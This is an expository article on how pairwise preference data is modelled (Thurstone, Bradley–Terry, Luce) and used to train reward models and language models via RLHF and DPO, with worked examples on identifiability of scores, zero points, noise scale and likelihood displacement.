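# What internal representations can pairwise preference data identify and instill in a model

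## How do pairwise choices become scores, and how do those scores train a language model?

A pairwise comparison is a judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better than the other. Each judgment provides a single bit of information. Developers of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, collect these judgments from annotators and users to train the models to write answers people prefer. They usually first fit a scoring function, which gives every response a number, and then adjust the language model to favour responses with high numbers.

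The statistics behind the scoring function date from the 1920s, when psychologists wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. They could mostly ignore what went on inside the judge. Researchers can read and alter the inside of a language model, so the question of what goes on there does arise. It helps to distinguish the preferences people express, the scoring function fitted to those preferences, and the internal states of the trained network.

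*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, said that this was as of its last update, and advised checking recent sources. The person preferred the second answer, and the dataset records that choice. Liu and colleagues say the practical reason for collecting data this way is that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

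### Scores behind choices

The oldest model in the family comes from psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone started from the observation that the same person, comparing the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions, will sometimes reverse the verdict. He supposed that each specimen evokes a reaction that fluctuates around a most common value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen evokes the greater reaction at that moment. The law did not depend on what the reaction was, so readers could think of it as "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical".

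Thurstone spaced his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The distance between two specimens is then

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the two reactions, r is the correlation between them, and x₁₂ is the observed proportion of wins converted into standard deviations (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1). If r can differ from pair to pair, the equations can't be solved. With one r for the whole series, n specimens leave 2n − 1 unknowns, and at least five specimens are needed to supply enough observed proportions. Thurstone therefore listed simpler cases. In the simplest, Case V, all spreads are equal and the reactions are independent, so the distance is 1.414 times x₁₂, with the common spread as the unit. Later writers usually mean Case V by "the Thurstone model", although Thurstone himself recommended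 it only for "rather coarse scaling".

Thurstone meant his law of comparative judgment to apply to value judgments as well as to judgments of weights and shades of grey. *The Measurement of Value*, a collection of his papers, applies it to the relative seriousness of offences, among other things. He also thought the law would apply to a group as well as to a single observer, provided the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features of the items being compared.

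Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at a very similar model in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his own interest to taste tests, where no natural measuring scale exists and tasters tire if they have to judge many samples at once. The two statisticians gave each item a positive "worth" and set the probability that A beats B at A's worth divided by the sum of both worths. (The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had published the same formula for chess players in the 1920s.) If the latent score s is the logarithm of the worth, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

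P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Statisticians call such a curve a link function. Thurstone's model uses the cumulative normal curve as its link function. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score difference equals the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of winning to the probability of losing.

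If annotators comparing three responses to one prompt prefer A to B 73.1% of the time and A to C 88.1% of the time, the odds of A against B are 0.731/0.269, or about 2.72, and the odds of A against C are about 7.4. The natural logarithms of these odds are about 1 and 2, so A scores 1 above B and 2 above C. B therefore scores 1 above C, and the model predicts that annotators would prefer B to C 73.1% of the time, although nobody has compared them. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives the general formulas for deriving the third pair's probability from the other two. Thurstone's version predicts about 71% for B against C from the same two percentages. Distinguishing the two models using this pair alone would take roughly 2,500 comparisons, even if the other two rates were known exactly.

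Real data can contradict the prediction. Bradley analyzes a taste test with 372 judgments on four product variants, in which nobody compared the third variant with the fourth. The fitted worths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, which implies that the third would beat the fourth about 62% of the time. A test of fit on the pairs that tasters compared gave no reason to doubt the model. Bradley reports that the model usually fits well in food research, and that when it fails, one of the products often has a characteristic that the others lack. The same problem could arise with language models, whose responses can differ in length, tone, accuracy and much else at once.

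In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula without assuming hidden reactions. He started from his choice axiom, a condition on observable choices. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) states the axiom alongside more than a dozen other justifications for the model. Suppose people choosing among all three responses pick A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9.0%. If C is withdrawn, the axiom requires A and B to keep the same ratio, so A's share becomes 66.5/91.0, which is 73.1% again. Whenever the axiom holds, every option has a worth, and the chance of choosing it from any set is its worth divided by the total worth of the set.

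The axiom can seem wrong when options are similar. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions the standard objection, the red bus–blue bus problem. A traveller takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. If a blue bus is added that is equally attractive and differs only in colour, the axiom implies that the car's share falls to a third. Most people would expect the car to keep its half and the two buses to split the other half.

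### What "identified" means

Yellott also settled how Luce's axiom relates to Thurstone's fluctuating reactions. If the fluctuations are independent and follow the double exponential distribution, a skewed bell curve, Thurstone's theory yields exactly Luce's choice probabilities. Other distributions yield the same probabilities for choices between two options, but only the double exponential does so for choices among three or more. Correlated reactions raise a similar difficulty, because anything that raises or lowers all of an observer's reactions together cancels out of every choice and can't be detected from them.

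A researcher could therefore know the exact probability of every pairwise choice and still not know how the reactions behind those choices fluctuate. The distribution of the reactions is not identified, meaning that the probabilities of all observable choices do not determine it uniquely. More data reduces the error in estimating an identified quantity, but it cannot distinguish between distributions of reactions that predict the same choice probabilities.

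What the preference data can identify depends on the assumed model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they identify the gap of 1 between A and B in the example, but not the zero point, since scores of 102, 101 and 100 would fit as well as 2, 1 and 0. The choice of link function sets the unit. If majorities of annotators preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could reproduce all three preferences.

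### Training a reward model

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) brought the Bradley–Terry model to training neural networks on human feedback. In its method, a person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and marks one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. Pairs marked impossible to compare are left out of the data. The method treats reward, the number that a learning system tries to maximise, as a latent factor that explains the person's judgments. The difference in predicted reward between two clips gives the probability that the person prefers one of them, just as the difference in Elo points between two chess players gives the probability that one of them wins.

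*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, established the usual method for training language models on pairwise choices. Developers take a network trained to predict text in a very large corpus and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. This starting model then produces two responses to a prompt, and an annotator labels one as better.

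A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict the labels. Developers usually build it from a copy of a language model without its final, word-predicting layer. The network takes the prompt and one response as input, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). The last layer's list, often taken at the final token, is the hidden vector. It has 4,096 entries in Meta's LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. A score head replaces the removed layer. It multiplies each entry in the hidden vector by a weight and adds up the products to get the response's score.

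The network scores both responses, and training adjusts it to reduce the logistic loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(s_chosen − s_rejected)

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. If a pair has many labels and 73.1% of them favour A, the average loss is lowest when A scores 1 above B, so minimising it recovers the Bradley–Terry gap. Most pairs get only a few labels, but the same weights score every response, so what the network learns from one prompt carries over to others.

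When many pairs share the same responses, the reward model can overfit, meaning it learns accidents of the training examples. Annotators for InstructGPT ranked several responses at a time, so each ranking yielded many overlapping pairs. When the developers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

Liu and colleagues point out that if the hidden vectors stay fixed and only the score head learns, fitting the head is ordinary logistic regression on difference vectors. Each difference vector is the chosen response's hidden vector minus the rejected response's. Any part of the hidden vector that never differs between the two responses in a pair drops out, so the data cannot determine its weight. Developers usually train the whole network, however, so the same labels shape both the hidden vectors and the weights on them.

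### From scores to a changed language model

A reward model only grades. To change what the language model writes, developers let it produce responses, have the reward model score them, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more probable. Most descriptions of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) name an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step. The quantity to maximise is

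average score − β · KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The second term penalizes the language model for moving away from the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/p₀) over the trained model's responses, where p is a response's probability under the trained model and p₀ is its probability under the starting model. The reward model was trained on responses from the starting model, so it may be badly wrong about unusual text. Without the penalty, the language model can drift towards poorly written responses that the reward model scores highly.

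*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the known result that, in the best possible solution, each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(score/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. For the three responses from earlier, with scores 2, 1 and 0, the new probabilities depend heavily on the starting model.

| Response | Score | Even start | After, β = 1 | Uneven start | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 |
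|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 33.3% | 66.5% | 2% | 11.7% | 42.3% |
| B | 1 | 33.3% | 24.5% | 8% | 17.2% | 22.9% |
| C | 0 | 33.3% | 9.0% | 90% | 71.1% | 34.8% |

The scores are the same in every column. When the model starts with equal probabilities for every response, training gives it Luce's choice probabilities. When it starts from the uneven probabilities and β is 1, it still writes C most of the time after training, although C has the lowest score.

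Rafailov and colleagues then turn the result around. If the scores determine the best model, the best model must also reveal the scores. Solving for the score gives β·log(p/p₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so that term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains can go straight into the logistic loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(β·log[p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)] − β·log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)])

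This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). It needs only the comparisons, the language model and a frozen copy of the starting model, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. As a check, from the uneven start in the table with β at 1, A's probability grows by a factor of 5.8 and B's by a factor of 2.1. The ratio of these factors is 2.72, and its natural logarithm is 1, the original gap between A and B.

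Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs the model currently ranks most wrongly. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes DPO as a standard alternative to RLHF for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

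DPO's implicit score is a comparison between the output probabilities of two networks, the trained model and the reference model, so anyone who has both can compute it. The derivation does not require the trained model to represent that score, or anything like it, in any of its layers, although the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", could suggest that it does.

### Features and instilled preferences

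In the South African president example, the preferred answer named a more recent president and was also longer and more cautious. A reward model that scores it higher might be responding to any of these properties, or to a mixture. With enough varied comparisons, in which accuracy and length vary independently, the data can determine how the score depends on each. Even then, two networks could give identical scores to every response but compute them through different intermediate quantities. Identifying the features is therefore a much stronger claim than identifying the scoring function, because it requires determining what the network computes to produce the score differences between responses, not just the differences themselves.

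Instilling a preference means producing it in a language model through training. A developer can fit an excellent reward model, but no language model changes if the reward model is never used. Conversely, DPO may make a model favour cautious answers even if nobody has worked out which property of the answers the annotators were rewarding. Rafailov and colleagues write of instilling "behaviors", which are easier to check than internal representations because a researcher can offer the model two options and see which it chooses. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences", and a trained model's revealed preferences need not match the labels it learned from. Finding out whether anything inside the model corresponds to them requires other tools.

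Those tools work on activations. An activation is the vector of internal values that a network computes at a given layer and token, such as the reward model's hidden vector. A direction is a particular weighted combination of those values, and an activation lies further along the direction when that combination is larger. The score head defines one such direction, and the score rises as the activation moves along it.

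A linear probe is a linear predictor that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a response is polite. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test this more directly by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. If pushing activations along the politeness direction makes the model choose polite answers more often, activity along that direction can affect its choices.

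## Do comparisons fix a zero point?

Choice probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model depend only on score differences, so adding the same constant to every score (a shift in location) leaves the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot determine which zero point is correct, no matter how many are collected.

The organisers of a chess rating list can fix the zero point by choosing one number for the whole list. Annotators of language model responses usually compare them only within a prompt, so each prompt needs its own zero point. Suppose a second prompt has responses D and E, and annotators prefer D 73.1% of the time, which again means a gap of 1. If A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0 as before, then D and E could score 1 and 0, or 11 and 10. Both sets of scores fit the data equally well, although D is worse than A in the first and far better in the second. A dataset with 50,000 prompts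 leaves at least 50,000 zero points undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues therefore count two scoring functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

### Where the constant matters

Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt x does not change which language model is best under the KL penalty. That model's probability for each response is the response's old probability times exp(score/β), divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses to x. Adding c multiplies both the product and Z(x) by exp(c/β), so the factor cancels.

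For the uneven start in the earlier table, with β at 1, the three products are 0.148, 0.217 and 0.900, and their sum, Z, is 1.265. Raising the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 5, 4 and 3 multiplies every product and Z by 20.1, so Z becomes 25.4 and the percentages in the table stay the same. Developers can benefit from this freedom to shift the scores. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier work made the scores average zero for each prompt, which reduces their variance during reinforcement learning.

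Comparisons alone don't determine which answers pass a fixed threshold. A company might send an answer automatically if it scores above 0.5 and pass it to a member of staff otherwise. If answers A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, the system sends A and B. If they score −1, −2 and −3, it sends none of them, yet both sets of scores fit the comparisons equally well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends an additional calibration step, which converts scores into probabilities, before using a reward model for safety checks or for routing requests.

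The same problem affects anyone who pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. If the constants were pure noise, removing them should do no harm. *Poolwise* (2026) tested this by subtracting a baseline from each prompt's scores, which leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged. The selected responses got worse. Depending on the reward model, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected responses came from the third of prompts with the best-rated candidates, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated. For WildReward-8B, a reward model whose developers trained it for comparisons across prompts, the average helpfulness rating of the selected responses fell by 0.165, from 3.24.

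The constant that a real reward model adds to every score for a prompt carries some information about quality, even though comparisons within a prompt can't determine it. A plausible explanation is that the same weights score every response. If answers with correct arithmetic usually beat answers with errors, the score head learns a positive weight for correct arithmetic, so when all the answers to a prompt are correct, they all get high scores. This works only if the features that make one answer better than another to the same prompt also make answers to some prompts better than answers to others. The dataset's comparisons can't be used to check that assumption, because adding any function of the prompt to the scores, such as a bonus for questions about cookery, would leave the loss exactly the same.

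### Linking the comparisons

Statisticians represent the data as a graph, with a point for each item and a line between any two items that someone has compared. If the graph is connected, meaning a path links every pair of items, one extra constraint determines all the scores. Fang and colleagues mention two common constraints: making the scores sum to zero, or setting a chosen reference item's score to zero. If the graph has separate pieces, each piece has its own free constant. When items are compared only within the same prompt, there is at least one piece per prompt.

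The Bradley–Terry model does not require the two responses being compared to answer the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that annotators should compare responses to different prompts because this would improve annotation quality. Under assumptions such as normally distributed scores, such responses tend to differ more in score, so annotators should order them correctly more often. These comparisons would also link the pieces of the graph. But annotators would have to decide whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre proof, and it is unclear whether people have stable answers to such questions.

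A connected graph is enough when the choice probabilities are known, but real datasets contain a limited number of wins and losses. If A has won all ten of its comparisons, raising A's score always improves the fit, and the best estimate is infinite. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 theorem by Ford that says when this can't happen. Finite, unique estimates exist exactly when, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. (They are unique once a constraint has fixed the zero point.)

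Many preference datasets fail this condition. If a prompt has two responses and one label, the losing response has no wins. If each response had its own score, the loss would be 0.69 at a score gap of 0, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it would keep falling as the gap grew. Sharing weights across prompts helps, because a change to a weight that improves the fit on one pair may worsen it on another. A penalty on large scores guarantees a finite solution. It also makes the scores in each piece of the graph add up to zero, so the fitted scores have a zero point that comes from the penalty rather than from the annotators.

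Even a connected graph can be only weakly connected, with a few comparisons joining large groups of items. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) measure the strength of this connection in a way that also works for neural networks. For any two scoring functions that a given kind of model could learn, they divide how much the two disagree about the score gaps in the training comparisons by how much they disagree about responses to the same prompt in the test data. The connectivity degree is the smallest value this ratio can take. When it is close to zero, two scoring functions can agree on nearly everything annotators compared and still rank the test responses differently. Constants that depend only on the prompt cancel out of the ratio, so this uncertainty is in addition to the missing zero points.

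Pukdee and colleagues tried the measure on real data by training score heads on frozen hidden vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets. They tested all four on prompts from UltraFeedback and took the correct answers from a separate reward model. The margin is the typical size of the learned score gaps.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
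|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. The two safety datasets therefore provide little information about many of the differences that matter in the test, and SHP beats them despite its smaller margins. UltraFeedback does best despite having less connectivity than SHP. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to UltraFeedback's larger margins, but it also has an advantage because the test uses its own kind of prompt. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but no higher accuracy. With only four datasets, the table is weak evidence that connectivity predicts accuracy.

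In the synthetic experiments, where the true scores were known, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing comparisons to increase connectivity helped only when the gaps between true scores were large enough to learn.

### Why a preferred response can become less likely

DPO has a zero point of a kind, because its implicit score, β · log(p/p₀), is zero for a response whose probability has not changed. In the example above, the best model's implicit scores for A, B and C are 1.76, 0.76 and −0.24. Each is below the original score by β · log Z(x) = 0.24, which depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in the DPO loss, so the loss constrains only the difference in log(p/p₀) between the chosen and rejected responses.

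If annotators had compared all three responses, the two gaps would determine all three probabilities, because probabilities add up to 100%. But a real prompt has an enormous number of possible responses, and the dataset typically compares only two of them. The loss does not depend on the pair's total probability. The table shows two possible results of training on one comparison, with β = 1.

| | Before training | Preferred response gains | Preferred response loses |
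|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Rejected response | 20% | 6% | 1% |
| All other responses | 60% | 34% | 89% |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Either way, the preferred response ends up ten times as likely as the rejected one, and the loss improves by the same amount. But in the last column, the model produces the preferred response half as often as before, and nobody has checked whether the responses that replaced it are any good.

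Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that the DPO loss itself can cause preferred responses to lose probability. The loss also corresponds to a version of the reinforcement learning problem that penalises changes only to responses in the dataset. In the best solutions to that version, every response in the dataset, including the preferred ones, falls to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original probability, provided some response outside the dataset scores at least as high.

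Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the loss falls. They produced it in a very simple setting, training on one prompt at a time with one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. This was mostly harmless, since variants such as "yes" became more likely. But when they trained OLMo-1B, a smaller model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

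The last layer of the language model has a vector for each word, and a word becomes more likely when the hidden vector points more in its direction. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Because the two words have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share, and the remaining direction can favour words that mean something quite different.

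Razin and colleagues then tried to train two models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. For more than 70% of requests, both responses were refusals, so the comparison was between two similar texts. DPO reduced the loss, but it also reduced the share of training requests that the models refused, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

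For longer responses, they predict the effect with a similarity score called CHES:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. The CHES score is high when the two sums overlap more than H⁺ overlaps with itself. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 comparisons with different CHES scores. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. When they kept only the 5% of refusal comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them.

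Later work also reports the effect, though its severity varies. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds it on test data as well as training data. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass through the data, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three passes. With a smaller model and another dataset, the figure was 35.57%. Some reports also define the effect more loosely. *ACPO* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text. It describes preferred responses whose implicit score rose and then fell to about +2, while the score of the rejected ones reached −25. Scores start at zero, so those preferred responses had lost only part of an earlier gain.

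A common remedy is to add a loss term that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response, and so depends on the level of that probability, not just on a difference. In the refusal experiment, this term prevented the drop, although filtering the data raised refusals more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also reports little decline with such a term, but does not test training without it.

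### When the preferred response is sure to gain

Likelihood displacement is not specific to language models. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) reproduce it in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* with two features and two weights. Response a has features (1, 0), b has (2, 0), and c has (0, 1). A response's score is the weighted sum of its features. Learning that a is better than b pushes the first weight down, say from 0 to −1. Response a then scores −1 and b scores −2, which ranks them correctly. But a has also dropped below c, which stayed at 0, even though the only comparison favored a.

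A related paper, *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025), identifies which guarantees still hold. If a model is at a well-behaved minimum of its loss, adding a new comparison with a very small weight will not shrink the preferred response's lead over the rejected one. These conditions are mild, and the result covers DPO.

The preferred response's own score needs a stronger condition. Let g⁺ be the gradient of its score, meaning the list of how much the score changes with each parameter of the network, and let g⁻ be the same for the rejected response. A small enough training step on this comparison raises the preferred score if

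g⁺ · g⁺ > g⁺ · g⁻

In the two-feature example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so a's score falls. CHES has the same form, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. In both results, the preferred response's score is at risk of falling when any change to it moves the rejected response's score at least as much.

It is harder still to guarantee that the preferred response's probability won't fall, because that probability also depends on every other response. Bareilles and colleagues show that it can't fall if the preferred response keeps or extends its lead over every alternative. This condition always holds in a generalised Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for each response, but such a model can't score responses it hasn't seen. They consider the condition unlikely to hold for language models. When they trained six Llama models on UltraFeedback, the preferred response's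 score sometimes rose after a training step and sometimes fell.

Fageot and colleagues find models that generalise but never lower an item's score because it won a comparison. In one of their examples, a video's score is the sum of a score for its channel and a score of its own. When a video wins a comparison, its score rises, and so do the scores of the channel's other videos. The guarantee covers linear models with suitable features, but not a language model whose features change during training.

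### What an outside anchor adds

To use scores across prompts, developers need some information about the scores' absolute level. The simplest option is to set the score of a reference answer to zero for each prompt. A positive score then means "better than the reference", but the reference may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another.

An absolute rating does more. Suppose raters say whether each response is good enough to send. In Bradley–Terry terms, they are comparing it with a fixed standard, and that standard becomes an extra item linked to every prompt. If 73.1% of raters approve of B, then B scores 1 above the standard. With the standard at zero, A scores 2 and C scores 0. If half the raters approve of D, it scores 0 as well, so D and C are equally good although nobody compared them. In principle, one well-measured response per prompt is enough, because the comparisons supply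 the other gaps. (A second anchor of known value would also help to fix the spread of the scores.)

This depends on raters applying the same standard to every prompt. If they are strict about medical advice and lenient about jokes, their ratings will reintroduce a different constant for each prompt. When developers use the ratings to calibrate the reward model's scores, they also have to take the prompt into account, because a single curve that converts scores to approval rates can't correct constants that differ between prompts. If the reward model gives D a score of 11 and A a score of 2, any rising curve will predict a higher approval rate for D, even if raters approve of A far more often.

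## Do comparisons fix how large a preference is?

Moving the zero point does not change the differences between scores. In the running example, A scores 1 above B and 2 above C wherever zero is. The conclusion that people's preference for A over C is twice as large as their preference for A over B depends partly on their choices and partly on assumptions about the noise in those choices.

### Noise as the unit

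The usual Bradley–Terry formula leaves out one number, which measures how noisy people's choices are. With that number, τ, the formula is

P(A beats B) = sigmoid((s_A − s_B) / τ)

Comparisons can't determine the scale of the scores, however many are collected, because doubling all the scores and the noise scale τ together leaves every choice probability unchanged. For example, a choice rate of 73.1% means a score gap of 1 if τ is 1, but a gap of 2 if τ is 2. The Bradley–Terry model sets τ to 1 by convention, so its scores are measured in units of the noise.

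Suppose two teams of annotators prefer A to B equally strongly, but one team works in a hurry and its choices are twice as noisy. The careful team picks A 73.1% of the time and the hurried team 62.2%. A developer who fits the standard model to each team separately gets a gap of 1 for the careful team and 0.5 for the hurried one, because the hurried team's choices look exactly like those of careful people with a weaker preference.

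If the noise is the same throughout a dataset, the ratio of two gaps depends on the link function but not on τ.

### How the curve changes the gaps

Under Thurstone's normal curve, 73.1% corresponds to a gap of 0.616 and 88.1% to a gap of 1.180, measured in standard deviations of the difference between the two reactions. The gap between A and C is therefore 1.92 times the gap between A and B, instead of twice. This leaves a gap of 0.564 between B and C, so Thurstone's model predicts about 71% for that pair instead of 73%.

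The curves differ more when choices are lopsided. The table shows the gap each choice rate implies, as a multiple of the gap for 73.1%. The last column uses a straight line from 0% to 100%, which is unrealistic but useful for contrast.

| Choice rate | Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | Normal (Thurstone) | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 88.1% | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.65 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.78 | 2.12 |
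| 99.9% | 6.91 | 5.02 | 2.16 |

The choice rates are the same in every column, so the differences come entirely from the curve that the analyst assumed.

An analyst could instead try to learn the curve from the data. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) assumes only that the probability of choosing a response depends on its score lead through some unknown non-decreasing curve. Under this assumption, any positive gap would fit the data on a single pair. But with three responses, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. A rule m that stretches all the gaps without changing any choice probability must therefore satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), and the only increasing functions that do so multiply every gap by the same constant. So with three or more responses per prompt and a rich enough range of gaps, the choice probabilities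 determine all the gaps up to one common unit, whatever the curve.

This result is about exact probabilities. In the running example, it would depend on whether people choose B over C 73% or 71% of the time, and real datasets rarely have enough labels to distinguish the two.

Assuming the wrong curve can make training less effective. Kallus simulated training with 1,000 comparisons and ten possible responses per prompt, and gradually changed the curve that generated the choices. With the curve furthest from the logistic one, the better response was chosen 56% of the time when the gap was 1 and 94% when it was 2. DPO, which assumes the logistic curve, did well when the choices followed that curve and got worse as they moved away from it. A method that estimated the curve during training did best throughout.

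### When some responses are noisier than others

So far every response has had the same amount of noise, as in Thurstone's Case V. In Case III the reactions are still uncorrelated but the spreads may differ:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Case IV is an approximation for spreads that differ only a little, and replaces the square root with (σ₁ + σ₂)/√2.

Unequal spreads are plausible for language models. An annotator may react to a plain factual answer much the same way every time, but find the same joke funny one day and tiresome the next. If A and B both have a spread of 1, a choice rate of 73.1% implies a gap of 0.87. If A's spread is 3 instead, the same choice rate implies a gap of 1.95, and we can't tell from that rate alone which case holds.

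Adding a third response gives only limited help in determining how large a preference is. If annotators also compare B with C and choose B 73.1% of the time, as the logistic curve predicts, the normal curve with equal spreads misses this rate by nearly two percentage points. With unequal spreads, it can fit all three choice rates perfectly in more than one way.

| Curve | Spreads of A, B and C | A's lead over B | B's lead over C |
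|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | equal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 1, 0.91, 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Normal | 1.5, 1.18, 1 | 1.18 | 0.95 |

In one of the normal models the two leads are the same size, and in the other A's lead over B is 23% larger. Three choice rates are too few to determine the four unknowns that Case III leaves for three responses (two gaps and two spreads, with the remaining spread as the unit). Four responses give six unknowns and six choice rates, so comparing every pair might determine the relative spreads. But most prompts in a preference dataset have only two responses, so any estimate of their spreads relies on the weights that the reward model shares between prompts.

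### Two anchors

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, put two heads on the same hidden vector. One predicts a response's mean score r and the other its spread s. The probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. They prove that comparisons can't determine r and s uniquely. Besides the zero point, the common scale is free: multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number changes no choice probability.

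They also prove that two absolute standards are enough to remove both freedoms. Let the standards sit at t₁ and t₂ on the score scale, with t₁ lower. For each response, take the probabilities of exceeding the two standards and convert them into standard deviations, z₁ and z₂. Then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s · z₁

Suppose "good enough to send" is at 0 and "excellent" is at 1. Raters call two responses, F and G, each excellent half the time, but they call F good enough 84% of the time and G only 69%. For F, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so its mean and spread are both 1. For G, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is 0, so its mean is also 1 but its spread is 2. Against an ordinary response with mean 0 and spread 1, F would win 76% of the time and G 67%. A model with equal noise for all responses would wrongly assign F a higher mean than G.

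The calculation depends on the normal curve and, like any use of absolute ratings, on consistent standards across prompts. The unit of preference is now the distance between "good enough" and "excellent", which is easier to interpret than a unit based on noise.

In the experiments, the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, so the scale came from those models rather than from the annotators. With Llama-3.2-3B and comparisons from the MultiPref dataset, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model, 73.2% for the two-headed model without anchors, and between 78.4% and 82.1% with anchors. On another benchmark, the Bradley–Terry model scored 59.3%, while two of the anchored versions scored 56.3% and 58.2%. The predicted means and spreads were strongly correlated without anchors. Anchors weakened the correlation,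 which suggests that they helped separate means from spreads.

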